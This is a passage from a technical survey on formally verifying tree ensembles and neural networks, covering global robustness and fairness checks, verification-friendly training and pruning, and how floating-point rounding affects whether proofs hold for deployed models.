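Chandra and colleagues wrote a tool, Vikriti, that uses a MILP solver to search three copies of the model for glitches. In a boosted model trained on the ijcnn1 dataset to resist attacks, it found glitches in 12 of the 22 features and proved that the other 10 had none above a very low magnitude. Each feature took about 30 seconds on average. The SMT solver Z3 didn't finish any of them within the 5,000-second limit.

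Training for robustness doesn't necessarily remove glitches. In diabetes prediction, Vikriti found them in all eight features of the ordinary model and in six features of the robustly trained one. Glitches can be much less common near real cases than these totals suggest. Vikriti found only 34 around the ijcnn1 test inputs that had produced 258 robustness violations. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they haven't tested this.

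### Measuring how much of the space fails

A single counterexample doesn't show how common violations are. BoxQTE, the tool in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measures the share of the input space where changing protected attributes can't change the predicted class. It can also exclude inputs below a confidence threshold and allow small changes in the other features.

BoxQTE searches for pairs of output configurations with different classes where changing a protected attribute can move an input from one to the other. For each pair, it finds the part of the first configuration's box where this can happen. This part is also made of boxes, so BoxQTE can compute its volume by multiplying side lengths.

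The tool gives anytime bounds on the share of the input space without violations. Suppose it has checked half of the space and found violations in 20% of the whole space. The share without violations is then at least 30%, the part already cleared, and at most 80%. The bounds meet once the tool has checked every box. In the toy ensemble, with ages from 0 to 100, the final share for height is 60%, because height can change the ensemble's output for everyone under 40.

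The experiments used boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five datasets, including census incomes and German credit records. BoxQTE computed the exact share in all 25 settings within ten minutes, taking 131 seconds on average with up to 17 tasks in parallel. Changing age alone could alter the prediction in 8.2% of the input space for a bank marketing dataset, and changing sex alone could do so in 2.2% for the credit data.

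Rare violations are hard to find by testing. Age could change the credit prediction in only 0.04% of the input space, and the best of four testing programs found 1,930 examples in an hour. BoxQTE located the violating regions and drew almost a million examples from them in 32 seconds. For the census model, BoxQTE proved within a tenth of a second that race and sex never changed the prediction on their own. The model probably never tests either feature, since the proof was so quick, but it could still use proxies for them.

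Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count regions instead of measuring volume. All the thresholds in a model divide the input space into a grid, and their tool, XCount, estimates how many cells are sensitive. A cell is sensitive if changing the chosen features can alter the model's output by more than a set amount, even if the class stays the same.

The choice of measure can greatly affect the result. The toy ensemble's thresholds create three age ranges, two height ranges and two BMI ranges, which combine into 12 cells. Height can change the answer in four cells, which are a third of the total but fill 40% of the space. It can change the *score* by more than 10 points in eight cells.

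XCount gives a statistical estimate, not a proof. In the experiments, its settings guaranteed a count within 10% of the true one with at least 90% probability. It solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within half an hour each, while the best general-purpose counting program solved 721. The models had 10 to 100 trees, and XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

Naik and colleagues also used these counts to compare census models trained with increasing penalties on complexity. The penalties barely affected accuracy, but stronger ones generally left fewer sensitive cells. A developer could use such counts to choose between models with similar test accuracy.

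The measures are less suitable for estimating harm directly. Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator that allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But that 1% could contain most of the real applicants or none of them, because both tools give crowded and empty parts of the space the same weight. To estimate harm, the regulator would also need to know how many applicants fall in the sensitive regions.

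### What network verifiers can do

Network verifiers can check global properties too. According to Naik and colleagues, Athavale's method extends an existing robustness verifier and approximates the function that turns scores into probabilities. Fairify makes fairness checks easier by removing neurons that stay inactive. FairQuant measures the percentage of inputs it can certify as fair or unfair, but it stops after a set number of steps and leaves the rest undecided.

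The BoxQTE paper adapts the approach of FairQuant and a similar tool to tree ensembles. The resulting program keeps splitting the input space until a part contains no violation. With a ten-minute limit, the best of three versions finished in nine of the 25 settings. No version finished when the non-protected features could also change slightly.

This result shows the benefit of working directly with a tree ensemble's boxes, but not how much harder networks are to analyse, because both programs were analysing trees. Trees should still have an advantage when measuring how much of the space fails. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, while a network's regions can have slanted sides, which makes their exact volume much harder to compute in many dimensions. The ACAS Xu results show that network verifiers can do well on yes-or-no questions about large regions, at least for small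 networks with five inputs.

### Is a far-fetched counterexample harmless?

Searches of the whole space often return people who don't exist. Varshney and colleagues asked whether changing only a person's sex could change a census income model's prediction. The solver returned an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has large capital gains and losses. The person has 16 years of education on the dataset's scale but only a high-school diploma. A bank or an employer could reasonably doubt that such a case is worth fixing.

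To find more realistic pairs, Varshney and colleagues use the training data in two ways. First, they favour common feature values by multiplying the shares of training examples that fall in each feature's interval, as if the features were independent, and looking for the pair with the highest product. Second, they find boxes that contain no training data, each defined by up to three features, and exclude them from the search.

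Using both methods reduced the average distance between the pairs and the nearest training data from 0.57 to 0.17. In a diabetes model, the ordinary search found an 81-year-old with 17 pregnancies and a BMI of 67. The new search found a 21-year-old with a BMI of about 33, whose prediction changed when blood pressure went from 70 to 79. The second case is much more useful to a doctor because a real patient could easily have similar values.

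A record close to the data can still describe an impossible person, though. When the census model was tested for sex, the new search returned two records of a married 46-year-old, one male and one female, that both list the relationship as "Husband". To compare realistic people, the verifier would have to change "Husband" to "Wife" along with sex. A rule linking the two columns can enforce this, but a distance measure can easily miss the mismatch.

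Real cases can also be rare in the data. Kumar's training data has only one nearly flat site, so the data-aware search might exclude similar places as an empty region, even though engineers may well need predictions for them. An attacker also has reason to search there, because an unusual input works as well as any other if the system accepts it.

A counterexample far from the data is weak evidence of present harm, but it is harmless only if the input is impossible or the system would reject it. It is safer to exclude only impossible inputs from the proof and use distance from the data to decide which counterexamples to examine first. If the search also excludes regions without data, a result of "no pair" proves the property only outside those regions, and the system would have to detect inputs inside them before relying on the model's answer.

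## Training and pruning models so that they can be verified

When a model is too slow to verify, its developer can change the model instead of the verifier. The developer can aim to make the model harder to fool, make it smaller, or give it a structure that makes exact checks fast. These aims can conflict. For example, training with noise made Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's forest slightly more robust but much slower to verify.

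### Training trees to resist attacks

Ordinary tree training picks the test at each node that best separates the classes in the training data. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead look for the test that works best after an attacker has moved training examples near the threshold to the other side in the most harmful way.

Suppose people aged 31, 34 and 39 belong to one class and people aged 41, 52 and 55 to the other. A threshold of 40 separates the classes, but if each age can shift by up to 2, the people aged 39 and 41 can both end up on the wrong side. A threshold of 46 always misclassifies the 41-year-old, but no one's age can shift enough to cross it, so its worst case is one error instead of two.

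In the same year, Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted models by minimising the worst-case loss directly. They could compute this loss exactly for trees with a single test, and for deeper trees they minimised an upper bound on it. On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3, their deeper trees had a verified accuracy of 87.5%.

Later work made robust training faster and more exact. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) replaced a slow search for the worst case with a formula. Other work looked for the best possible single robust tree. But these methods don't limit how deeper trees interact, so verifying the finished ensemble can still take exponential time.

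### Keeping thresholds apart

Large-spread ensembles, which Calzavara and colleagues introduced in 2023, remove this interaction. Let $k$ be the attacker's budget, meaning the largest distance by which the attacker can change an input. An ensemble is large-spread if any two thresholds $v$ and $v'$ on the same feature in *different* trees satisfy

$$|v - v'| > 2k$$

Take two trees that test only age:

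- Tree A gives 3 if age < 40, and −6 otherwise.
- Tree B gives 5 if age ≥ 50, and −6 otherwise.

A person aged 45 scores −12, which means "no". If the attacker can change the age by up to 6, lowering it to 39 reaches a leaf worth 3 in one tree, and raising it to 50 reaches a leaf worth 5 in the other. No single age reaches both leaves. Adding up the best reachable leaf of each tree therefore gives 8, which wrongly suggests that a "yes" is possible, when the highest score the attacker can reach is −1.

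With a budget of 4, the ensemble is large-spread because the thresholds are 10 apart, which is more than twice the budget. No age is now within 4 of both thresholds. At age 42 the attacker can change only tree A's output, and at 47 only tree B's. Adding up the best reachable leaves therefore gives the right answer, which for the 42-year-old is 3 − 6 = −3.

The same holds with many features. Thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than $2k$ apart, so no value can be within $k$ of thresholds in two trees. For any given input, the attacker can therefore use each feature against at most one tree. Attacks on different trees change different features, so they can't undo each other. Thresholds within a single tree may still be close together, because the single-tree method handles them exactly.

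For a forest that decides by majority vote, verification then takes three steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class.
2. Sort the trees by the size of this change, and select just enough of the cheapest ones to form a majority.
3. Combine their changes. If the combined change exceeds the budget, the model is robust.

The norm determines how to combine the changes. Suppose the attacker needs three votes, which require changes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the norm of the perturbation can be at most 0.05. The attack succeeds under the L-infinity norm, which counts only the largest change, but fails under the L1 norm, which adds the changes up to 0.06. For $m$ trees with $N$ nodes in total, the procedure runs in $O(N + m \log m)$ time under any of these norms.

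### Building a large-spread forest

It is hard to get such a forest by training an ordinary one and keeping only trees that satisfy the condition. Calzavara and colleagues proved that finding a given number of such trees is NP-hard. The approach also failed in their experiments because any two trees in an ordinary forest already broke the condition. Trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on the most informative features. The toy ensemble has this problem too, since its second and third trees both test whether height is below 200.

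The training program therefore moves thresholds as well as removing trees. It trains several times as many trees as it needs and picks one at random. It then repeatedly adds the tree that clashes with the chosen ones on the fewest features. Where two thresholds are too close, it pushes them apart by a random amount and repeats this until no clashes remain. If clashes remain after a set number of attempts, it discards the new tree.

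Large forests are harder to build this way because they have more thresholds to separate. The program can instead divide the features into groups and train a smaller forest on each group. Trees from different groups share no features, so their thresholds don't need to be separated from each other.

The table compares ordinary and large-spread forests of 101 trees with depth 6, at the largest budget tested on each dataset. REWEMA is a malware dataset, and both image datasets contain only two classes. "Robust" is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and robustly. Ranges appear where the verifier Silva couldn't decide every input within a second.

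| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from zero on MNIST to ten points on REWEMA. On Webspam, the large-spread forest lost nine points of accuracy and gained only one point of robustness. Many of that dataset's important features have values clustered near zero, so ordinary trees put their thresholds close together, and moving them apart reduces accuracy more.

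Calzavara and colleagues' tool, CARVE, verified the large-spread forest on the whole MNIST test set in 129 seconds, while another tool, Silva, took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 190 images unsolved with a limit of 60 seconds per image. Because the tools checked different models, the speedup reflects both the new structure and the new algorithm.

The developer also has to choose the budget before training. If a forest's thresholds are just far enough apart for a budget of 0.005, they are too close together for the fast method to apply at 0.015.

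### What changes for boosted trees

Under majority voting, every tree has one vote, so the attacker should always target the trees whose votes can be flipped with the smallest changes. In a boosted model, a small change might lower the score slightly while a larger one lowers it a lot, and the attacker has to choose between them. In 2024, Calzavara and colleagues worked out how much harder this makes verification.

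Verifying a large-spread ensemble stays easy under the L-infinity norm. The attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so attacking one tree does not reduce the budget for attacking the others. The verifier adds up the values of the most harmful reachable leaf in each tree. This sum was too loose a bound for the toy ensemble, but it is exact for a large-spread one, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

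Under the other norms they considered, including L0 (the number of changed features), L1 and L2, the trees compete for a shared budget. Suppose the attacker has a budget of 5 under the L1 norm and can do the following:

- lower the score by 4 at a cost of 3
- lower it by 3 at a cost of 2
- lower it by 5 at a cost of 4

The third attack does the most harm by itself, but the first two together lower the score by 7 and use the budget exactly. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Calzavara and colleagues proved that verification is NP-hard under these norms, even for large-spread boosted models.

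Their program goes through the trees one at a time and computes the greatest possible harm for each whole-number budget. This is fast when there are few budgets to consider, as when an attacker may change at most three features. For the L1 norm, it must first convert distances to whole numbers. Rounding the size of each change down and the budget up can cause false alarms, but never a false proof.

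Training boosted ensembles is simpler than training forests. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM so that once a tree uses a threshold on a feature, later trees can't use any threshold on that feature that would break the condition. This could be a serious restriction for some tables, because a yes-or-no column offers only one useful threshold, so apparently only one tree could use that column.

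Even so, large-spread boosted models lost little accuracy. For L-infinity attacks, they matched ordinary boosted models on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and Webspam. For L0 and L1 attacks, they lost at most three points. On Webspam, a boosted model with 101 trees reached 97% accuracy, compared with 85% for the large-spread forest at the same budget.

Calzavara and colleagues also ran tests on two datasets for detecting Twitter spam, with 15 and 25 features. Accuracy was at most two points below that of ordinary boosted models. Among other properties, they checked that changing a single easily manipulated feature by any amount never moves the score by more than a set limit. All the test records passed, and checking the larger dataset's 63,401 records took 12 seconds.

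It is less clear that these boosted models are more *robust*. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.015, the large-spread model was robust on 88% of inputs. The ordinary model's figure was somewhere between 47% and 89%, because Silva left so many inputs unsolved. Under the L1 norm, where both figures were exact, the large-spread model was less robust at the largest budget, 66% compared with 72%.

The speed advantage also varied. For 500 Fashion-MNIST images, the new tool took 4 seconds, while Silva took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary model of the same size. On MNIST at the smallest budget, Silva took 1 second and the new tool took 13. The comparisons used Silva and MILP, so they don't show how much faster the method is than Veritas or VoTE.

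### Making the ensemble smaller with LOP

The KU Leuven group took a different approach in *Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning* (Devos, Martens and colleagues, 2025). They give verification as one reason to compress a model. Their method, LOP, removes whole trees and parts of trees, then adjusts the remaining leaf values to compensate. It allows performance on validation data (examples held back from training) to fall by up to 0.5 percentage points.

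Devos, Oruç and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Ensemble Compression for Interpretability*, describe what appears to be an earlier version. It works down the trees one level at a time. At each level, it gives every subtree $n$ a coefficient $c_n$ and a constant $b_n$, and replaces the subtree's output $f_n(x)$ with

$$c_n f_n(x) + b_n$$

The program fits all these numbers together, with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. A subtree with a coefficient of zero always outputs $b_n$, so a single leaf can replace it. At the top level, this removes a whole tree.

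In the toy ensemble, suppose the program replaces the part of tree 2 for tall people, which gives −14 if age < 50 and 5 if not, with a single leaf worth −12. None of the model's answers change, but removing the test at age 50 also removes the contradiction that made the quick bound too loose. For the person aged 45 with height 215 and BMI 21, the largest reachable leaf values now add up to 3 − 12 + 7 = −2, so the quick bound proves that this "no" is robust to changes of 10. Proving this for the original model required a search.

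Devos and colleagues compared LOP with four other methods on XGBoost models for 14 datasets. LOP made the models about 50 times smaller on average and lost 0.6 points of performance. ForestPrune, which also removes subtrees, made them 33 times smaller and lost 0.4 points. The other three methods made them 1.5 to 8 times smaller. The abstract's claim that LOP often compresses "10 to 100 times better" than competing methods therefore fits these three much better than ForestPrune.

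The conference slides report size and performance but not verification time. A fiftyfold reduction in size could shorten verification greatly, but size alone is a poor predictor of verification time. Refitting the leaves could also move scores closer to the decision threshold, which would make the model less robust. A developer would have to run the verifier before and after pruning to know the benefit for a particular model.

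### When a proof carries over to the original model

A proof about a model pruned with LOP doesn't carry over to the original, because the two can make different predictions on some inputs. The developer has to deploy the pruned model for the proof to apply.

Other methods preserve every prediction. In the toy ensemble, for example, deleting tree 3 changes no predictions, because the first two trees alone add up to 2 for people under 40 and shorter than 200 centimetres, and to a negative number for everyone else.

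Emine, Forel and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, automate such deletions with a program called FIPE. It first looks for a small set of trees, with new weights, that reproduces the original predictions on a finite list of inputs. A MILP solver then searches the whole input space for an input where the two models disagree. If the solver finds one, FIPE adds it to the list and tries again. If none exists, the models are equivalent.

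On 11 datasets, FIPE reduced AdaBoost ensembles of 50 trees to between 9 and 35 trees, with no change in accuracy. AdaBoost is an older boosting method that combines trees by weighted vote. The results aren't directly comparable with LOP's, but they suggest that ensembles can be compressed much less when every prediction must be preserved.

Any proof about the predicted class, including proofs of robustness and individual fairness, carries over from FIPE's smaller model to the original, but proofs about scores or probabilities don't. For example, deleting tree 3 lowers the score of the 32-year-old with height 175 and BMI 20 from 9 to 2, although the answer stays "yes". The equivalence check can also be slow because it has to search the original model, but FIPE runs it only during pruning, and every later check can use the smaller model.

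A bound on the difference between the two models' scores could also be enough to apply a proof about the pruned model to the original. If the scores never differ by more than 2, proving that the pruned model's score stays below −2 also proves that the original's stays below zero. Veritas could in principle compute such a bound, because its general formula allows two different models.

*PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way, by preserving predictions only on inputs that resemble the data. It scores how unusual each input is, then uses held-out records to set a cutoff that a new record will meet with at least a chosen probability. In a synthetic example, FIPE reduced 30 trees to 11 and PINE reduced them to 4. On 12 public datasets, PINE improved compression by up to 30%.

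Under this relaxation, a robustness proof carries over to the original model only if the whole norm ball lies inside the preserved region. The probability guarantee also assumes that new records come from the same source as the old ones, but an attacker can choose an unusual input.

### Certified training for neural networks

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The simplest form of certified training uses interval arithmetic to compute limits on the network's outputs over the whole norm ball around each training example, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case. In the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, intervals gave a limit of 2 when the true maximum was 1. Certified training penalises such gaps, so the network learns weights that give tighter intervals. This also restricts what the network can learn, which lowers its accuracy.

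Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Training*, lessened this problem by propagating a smaller box inside the norm ball, around a particularly harmful input. The resulting bounds do not cover the whole ball, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks can exceed 95% accuracy. For changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, their certified network had 79.2% accuracy and 62.8% verified accuracy. At 8/255, these figures fell to 52.4% and 35.1%. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, raised verified accuracy at 8/255 only to 35.4%.

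Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, aimed mainly to make verification faster. They trained networks to have many zero weights and few unstable neurons. Having fewer unstable neurons made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the speedup from zero weights.

Training networks to be provably robust narrows the gap with trees considerably. α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of Kaulen's checks on networks trained this way. But checking these networks still takes exponential time in the worst case, while checking a large-spread boosted model under the L-infinity norm is guaranteed to be quick for every input.

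The losses in accuracy are hard to compare because the tasks differ so much. Large-spread boosting lost almost no accuracy on two-class problems with small input changes, while the CIFAR-10 results involve ten classes and allow changes about twice as large as those on Fashion-MNIST. Networks did better than trees when both were tested on the same image task. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, Müller and colleagues' networks reached a verified accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 87.5% for Andriushchenko and Hein's trees. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the trees reached 25.3%.

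Images favour neural networks, so these results don't settle the question for tabular data. The spam results suggest that some tabular models can be made quick to verify while losing a point or two of accuracy. But that speed applies to checks around individual inputs, and Calzavara and colleagues leave global robustness to future work.

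## Whether a proof holds for the software that runs

A fast proof is of little use if it doesn't apply to the program that makes the decisions. Most verification research assumes that a model's arithmetic is exact. Computers usually work in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and rounds most results. Single precision (32 bits) keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and double precision (64 bits) keeps 53, or about sixteen.

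A proof may therefore be about any of three things:

- the exact model, which is the mathematical function without rounding
- the verifier's copy of the model, which has its own number format and may have gone through a file conversion
- the deployed model, with its number format, order of operations and hardware

The three usually differ very little. The differences matter when a feature lies almost on a threshold or a score is close to the point where the class changes, and a proof has to cover those inputs too.

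### False proofs for neural networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on MILP. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and for each network picked 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They adjusted each image's brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched the norm ball around the adjusted image for a counterexample. They repeated the search for five ways of running each network in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the running network put in a different class, although MIPVerify had proved that none existed.

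The five versions compute the same mathematical function but round differently. One of them, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

These images were deliberately adjusted to be borderline cases, so the failure rate does not indicate the rate for ordinary inputs. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the adjusted ones. Its looser bounds happened to leave room for rounding errors. A complete verifier proves robustness right up to the limit, where a tiny rounding error can change the answer.

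A user might try to leave a margin for error by verifying robustness up to a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because in some networks the verifier's error could be much larger than the margin.

### Why the order of additions matters

In single precision, the sum of 1, $2^{-24}$ and −1 depends on the order of addition. The exact answer is $2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006. Adding 1 and −1 first gives this answer. Adding 1 and $2^{-24}$ first gives a number halfway between 1 and the next number the format can store, which the standard rule rounds to 1, so subtracting 1 leaves 0.

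Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this effect to distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the model's output in exact arithmetic, even if the verifier itself computes in floating point. A practically sound verifier bounds every output that the deployed model can produce. For the sum above, $2^{-24}$ is a correct lower bound on the exact output, but a deployed program that adds the numbers in the first order outputs 0, which is below that bound.

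Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic can miss possible outputs when the software may add numbers in any order. More advanced bound propagation methods have the same problem because they reduce to interval arithmetic for a plain sum.

The order can change for ordinary reasons, such as a different processor or batch size. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depended on such details. One of them classified 98.11% of test images correctly on a GPU in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time.

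They then tested eight verifiers, including one based on β-CROWN, on networks of this kind. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two networks. One of these networks reacted to the number format, and the other to a rare order of additions that never occurred in the eight software and hardware settings the researchers tried. Ordinary networks should vary far less, but these results show that a standard proof can't rule out such behaviour in a network from an untrusted source.

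Bound propagation can be practically sound if the deployed software always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rule as the software.

### What it costs to allow for rounding

Another solution is to bound the rounding error itself, whatever the order of additions. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adds such a bound to a quick robustness check. The check uses a constant $L$, which limits how much the predicted class's lead over a rival can change per unit of distance. In exact arithmetic, a lead of more than $L\epsilon$ at input $x$ guarantees that the rival can't win within distance $\epsilon$. Murray's version requires

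$$\hat m(x) - L\epsilon - (E_x + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0$$

for every rival. Here $\hat m(x)$ is the lead that the deployed network computes, $E_x$ limits the rounding error in that lead, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ limits the error at any other input in the ball.

The table shows how this allowance affects verified accuracy for single-precision networks, using Euclidean distance. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment to measure its rounding errors and internal values. These measurements give tighter limits. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

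| Dataset | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| higgs | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

With the measurements, higgs, the only tabular dataset here, lost 0.7 percentage points instead of 3.6. CIFAR-10 lost much more because its inputs are much larger relative to the allowed change, and the limit on rounding error grows with the size of the input. The size of its network is not the reason, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture.

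Each check takes a few milliseconds. The method certified nothing in half precision (16 bits), where rounding errors are much larger. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof.

Murray also measured how often rounding invalidates proofs about the exact model. For three ordinary image networks, a search found false proofs only at distances of about 0.000002 or less, and none among the test images at the usual distances. But when Murray altered the networks' weights to mislead the certifier, the search refuted 0.25% to 7.9% of the proofs, although the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Rounding therefore seems a small risk for networks that users train themselves, but a more serious one for networks that someone else supplies.

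### Trees compare numbers without rounding

A test such as age < 40 compares two stored numbers without doing any arithmetic, so the result is exact. If the verifier and the deployed model store inputs and thresholds in the same format and apply the same tests, every input reaches the same leaf in both. Rounding errors can't pass from one tree to the next, as they can between a neural network's layers, because no tree uses another's output.

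Problems arise when number formats differ. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, so double precision stores about 0.1000000000000000056 and single precision about 0.1000000015. Suppose a tree tests whether $x < 0.1$, with the threshold stored in single precision. An input of 0.1 in double precision is below the threshold and goes left. If the software first converts the input to single precision, it equals the threshold and goes right.

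*Float precision at split boundaries*, part of the documentation for the R package tidypredict, describes a real case. The package turns tree models into formulas or database queries. A model built with Cubist, a related rule-based method, stored the training value 6.226 as the threshold 6.2259998. Cubist converts an input of 6.226 to the same stored number, so the input doesn't count as greater than the threshold. A database that uses double precision treats the input as greater and applies a different rule.

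Such coincidences are plausible in tables, where prices and rounded measurements often repeat. Whole numbers are safer because single precision stores every one up to 16,777,216 exactly, so the conversion doesn't change ages, counts or yes-or-no columns.

A verifier can allow for the conversion by converting both ends of each feature's interval the same way. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so every converted input lies between the converted ends. This gives a real guarantee for trees, because their comparisons are exact after the conversion. If the software also rescales the features before making a prediction, the intervals must cover the rounding in that step too.

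### Adding up the leaves

Adding the leaf values involves rounding. Suppose three trees output 1, $2^{-24}$ and −1, and the answer is "yes" if the total is above zero. In single precision, adding them in that order gives 0, so the answer is "no", but adding 1 and −1 first gives $2^{-24}$, so the answer is "yes". A verifier could correctly prove that the exact model answers "yes" here, while the deployed model answers "no".

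The software may not follow the order of the trees in the model file. *TreeWalker* (2026) presents a program for fast prediction that rearranges the trees by default. The paper also measures XGBoost's rounding errors on 117,096 rows from 292 models. XGBoost's single-precision total differed from the correctly rounded double-precision total on every row, but never by more than 0.00004. TreeWalker adds in double precision, and its total differed on only seven rows, by less than $10^{-15}$.

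A standard result limits the error for any order of additions. If a model adds $n$ numbers $v_1,\dots,v_n$, then

$$|\text{computed total} - \text{exact total}| \le \big[(1+u)^{n-1} - 1\big]\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ for single precision and $2^{-53}$ for double. For 100 leaf values between −1 and 1, the single-precision error is at most about 0.0006. If a verifier proves that the exact total always stays below −0.0006, the deployed model must answer "no", whatever order it uses. A verifier that also adds in single precision can make an error of its own, so the margin should be about twice as large.

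A developer can also choose leaf values that add up exactly. The toy ensemble's leaves are whole numbers, so its totals involve no rounding. Totals are also exact if every leaf value is a multiple of 1/65,536 and the absolute values being added never total more than 256, because single precision can then store every partial sum exactly. The developer would round the leaves to such multiples, then verify and deploy the rounded model.

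Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses multiples of a fixed step, may reduce accuracy only slightly. *ZKBoost* (2026) trained boosted models this way, and their accuracy was within 0.9 percentage points of ordinary XGBoost on two datasets. Jia and Rinard suggest a similar remedy for networks, but a network would also have to round the values passed between its layers.

Dividing by the number of trees is another source of error in random forests. Suppose ten trees each give a class a probability of 1. In single precision, dividing each output by ten before adding gives about 1.0000001, which would violate the requirement that no probability exceed 1, whereas adding before dividing gives exactly 1. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore warn that the verifier and the deployed software must use the same precision and the same prediction formula. Their 2019 version of VoTE used single precision and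 added before dividing, to match the libraries scikit-learn and CatBoost.

### Converting the model for the verifier

Libraries also differ in how they treat an input exactly on a threshold. XGBoost sends an input left if its value is less than the threshold, while scikit-learn also sends it left if the two are equal. In the toy ensemble, a person aged 40 with height 175 and BMI 20 scores −13 − 1 + 7 = −7, a "no". If a converter changed the first test from age < 40 to age ≤ 40, the score would be 3 − 1 + 7 = 9, a "yes". Many people in a table are exactly 40, so this error could affect far more predictions than rounding does.

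Veritas uses strict "less than" tests. A converter can preserve a "less than or equal" test by raising the threshold to the next number the format can store. The developers' example on GitHub shows a scikit-learn forest converted to strict tests, but it prints the thresholds to only about six digits, too few to show such a small adjustment. Inputs that lie exactly on a threshold are therefore worth checking.

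The proofs by Devos and colleagues show that Veritas searches the mathematical model correctly. They don't cover rounding in the deployed software, and the project's GitHub page doesn't list the number format Veritas uses. Before relying on a Veritas proof with a narrow margin, a user would have to find the format in the source code of the installed version. Counterexamples are easier to confirm, because the user can run them through the deployed model.

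Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani converted Silva's models for VoTE. VoTE stored leaf values as 64-bit floating-point numbers, while Silva's files contained 32-bit integers that Silva turned into proportions during the analysis. They added the same step to VoTE so both tools worked with the same values.

Their check, which converts each model back to Silva's format, can catch lost or altered numbers, but it can miss a mistake that both conversions share. If one conversion changes ≤ to < and the other changes it back, the final file matches the original even though VoTE analysed a different model.

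Comparing the two models' behaviour would catch this mistake. For every test in every tree, the user can try the threshold and the nearest storable numbers on either side, choosing the other features so that the input reaches that test. If these inputs reach the same leaves in both models, the models apply the test identically. This needs only a few inputs per test, and common libraries can report which leaf an input reaches. Missing values need a separate check, because XGBoost sends them down a default branch.

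### Bugs in the verifiers

Programming errors can also make a verifier give a wrong answer. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* (Törnblom, 2020) describes a project at Linköping University that compared Silva and VoTE. The tools gave different robustness figures, and investigating the differences revealed bugs in both. The project summary gives no details, so it's unclear whether the bugs caused false proofs or only false alarms. In the comparison published the following year, the two tools reported the same number of robust images whenever they had solved the same number of images.

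A second verifier is most useful if different people wrote it and it shares no code with the first. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, for example, both gave false proofs because of a bug in code they shared. Even independent tools can give the same wrong answer if the user gives both the same badly posed question, such as a pairwise comparison that doesn't determine whether a class can win.

Adding a second verifier of a different kind, such as VoTE alongside a MILP solver, also helps. Jia and Rinard note that MILP solvers usually don't guarantee exact arithmetic, so rounding can also make a MILP proof about trees wrong.

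### Are trees easier to verify as deployed?

Trees have an advantage here that doesn't depend on the verifier's speed. Their tests are exact once the number formats match, and a simple formula bounds the error in the final sum. A network rounds at every layer, so a verifier has to track how those errors grow. Murray's results show that allowing for them reduces verified accuracy only modestly for some networks, including one for tabular data, but can also remove more than half of it. The advantage of trees depends on careful conversion, which the standard Veritas proofs don't automatically include.

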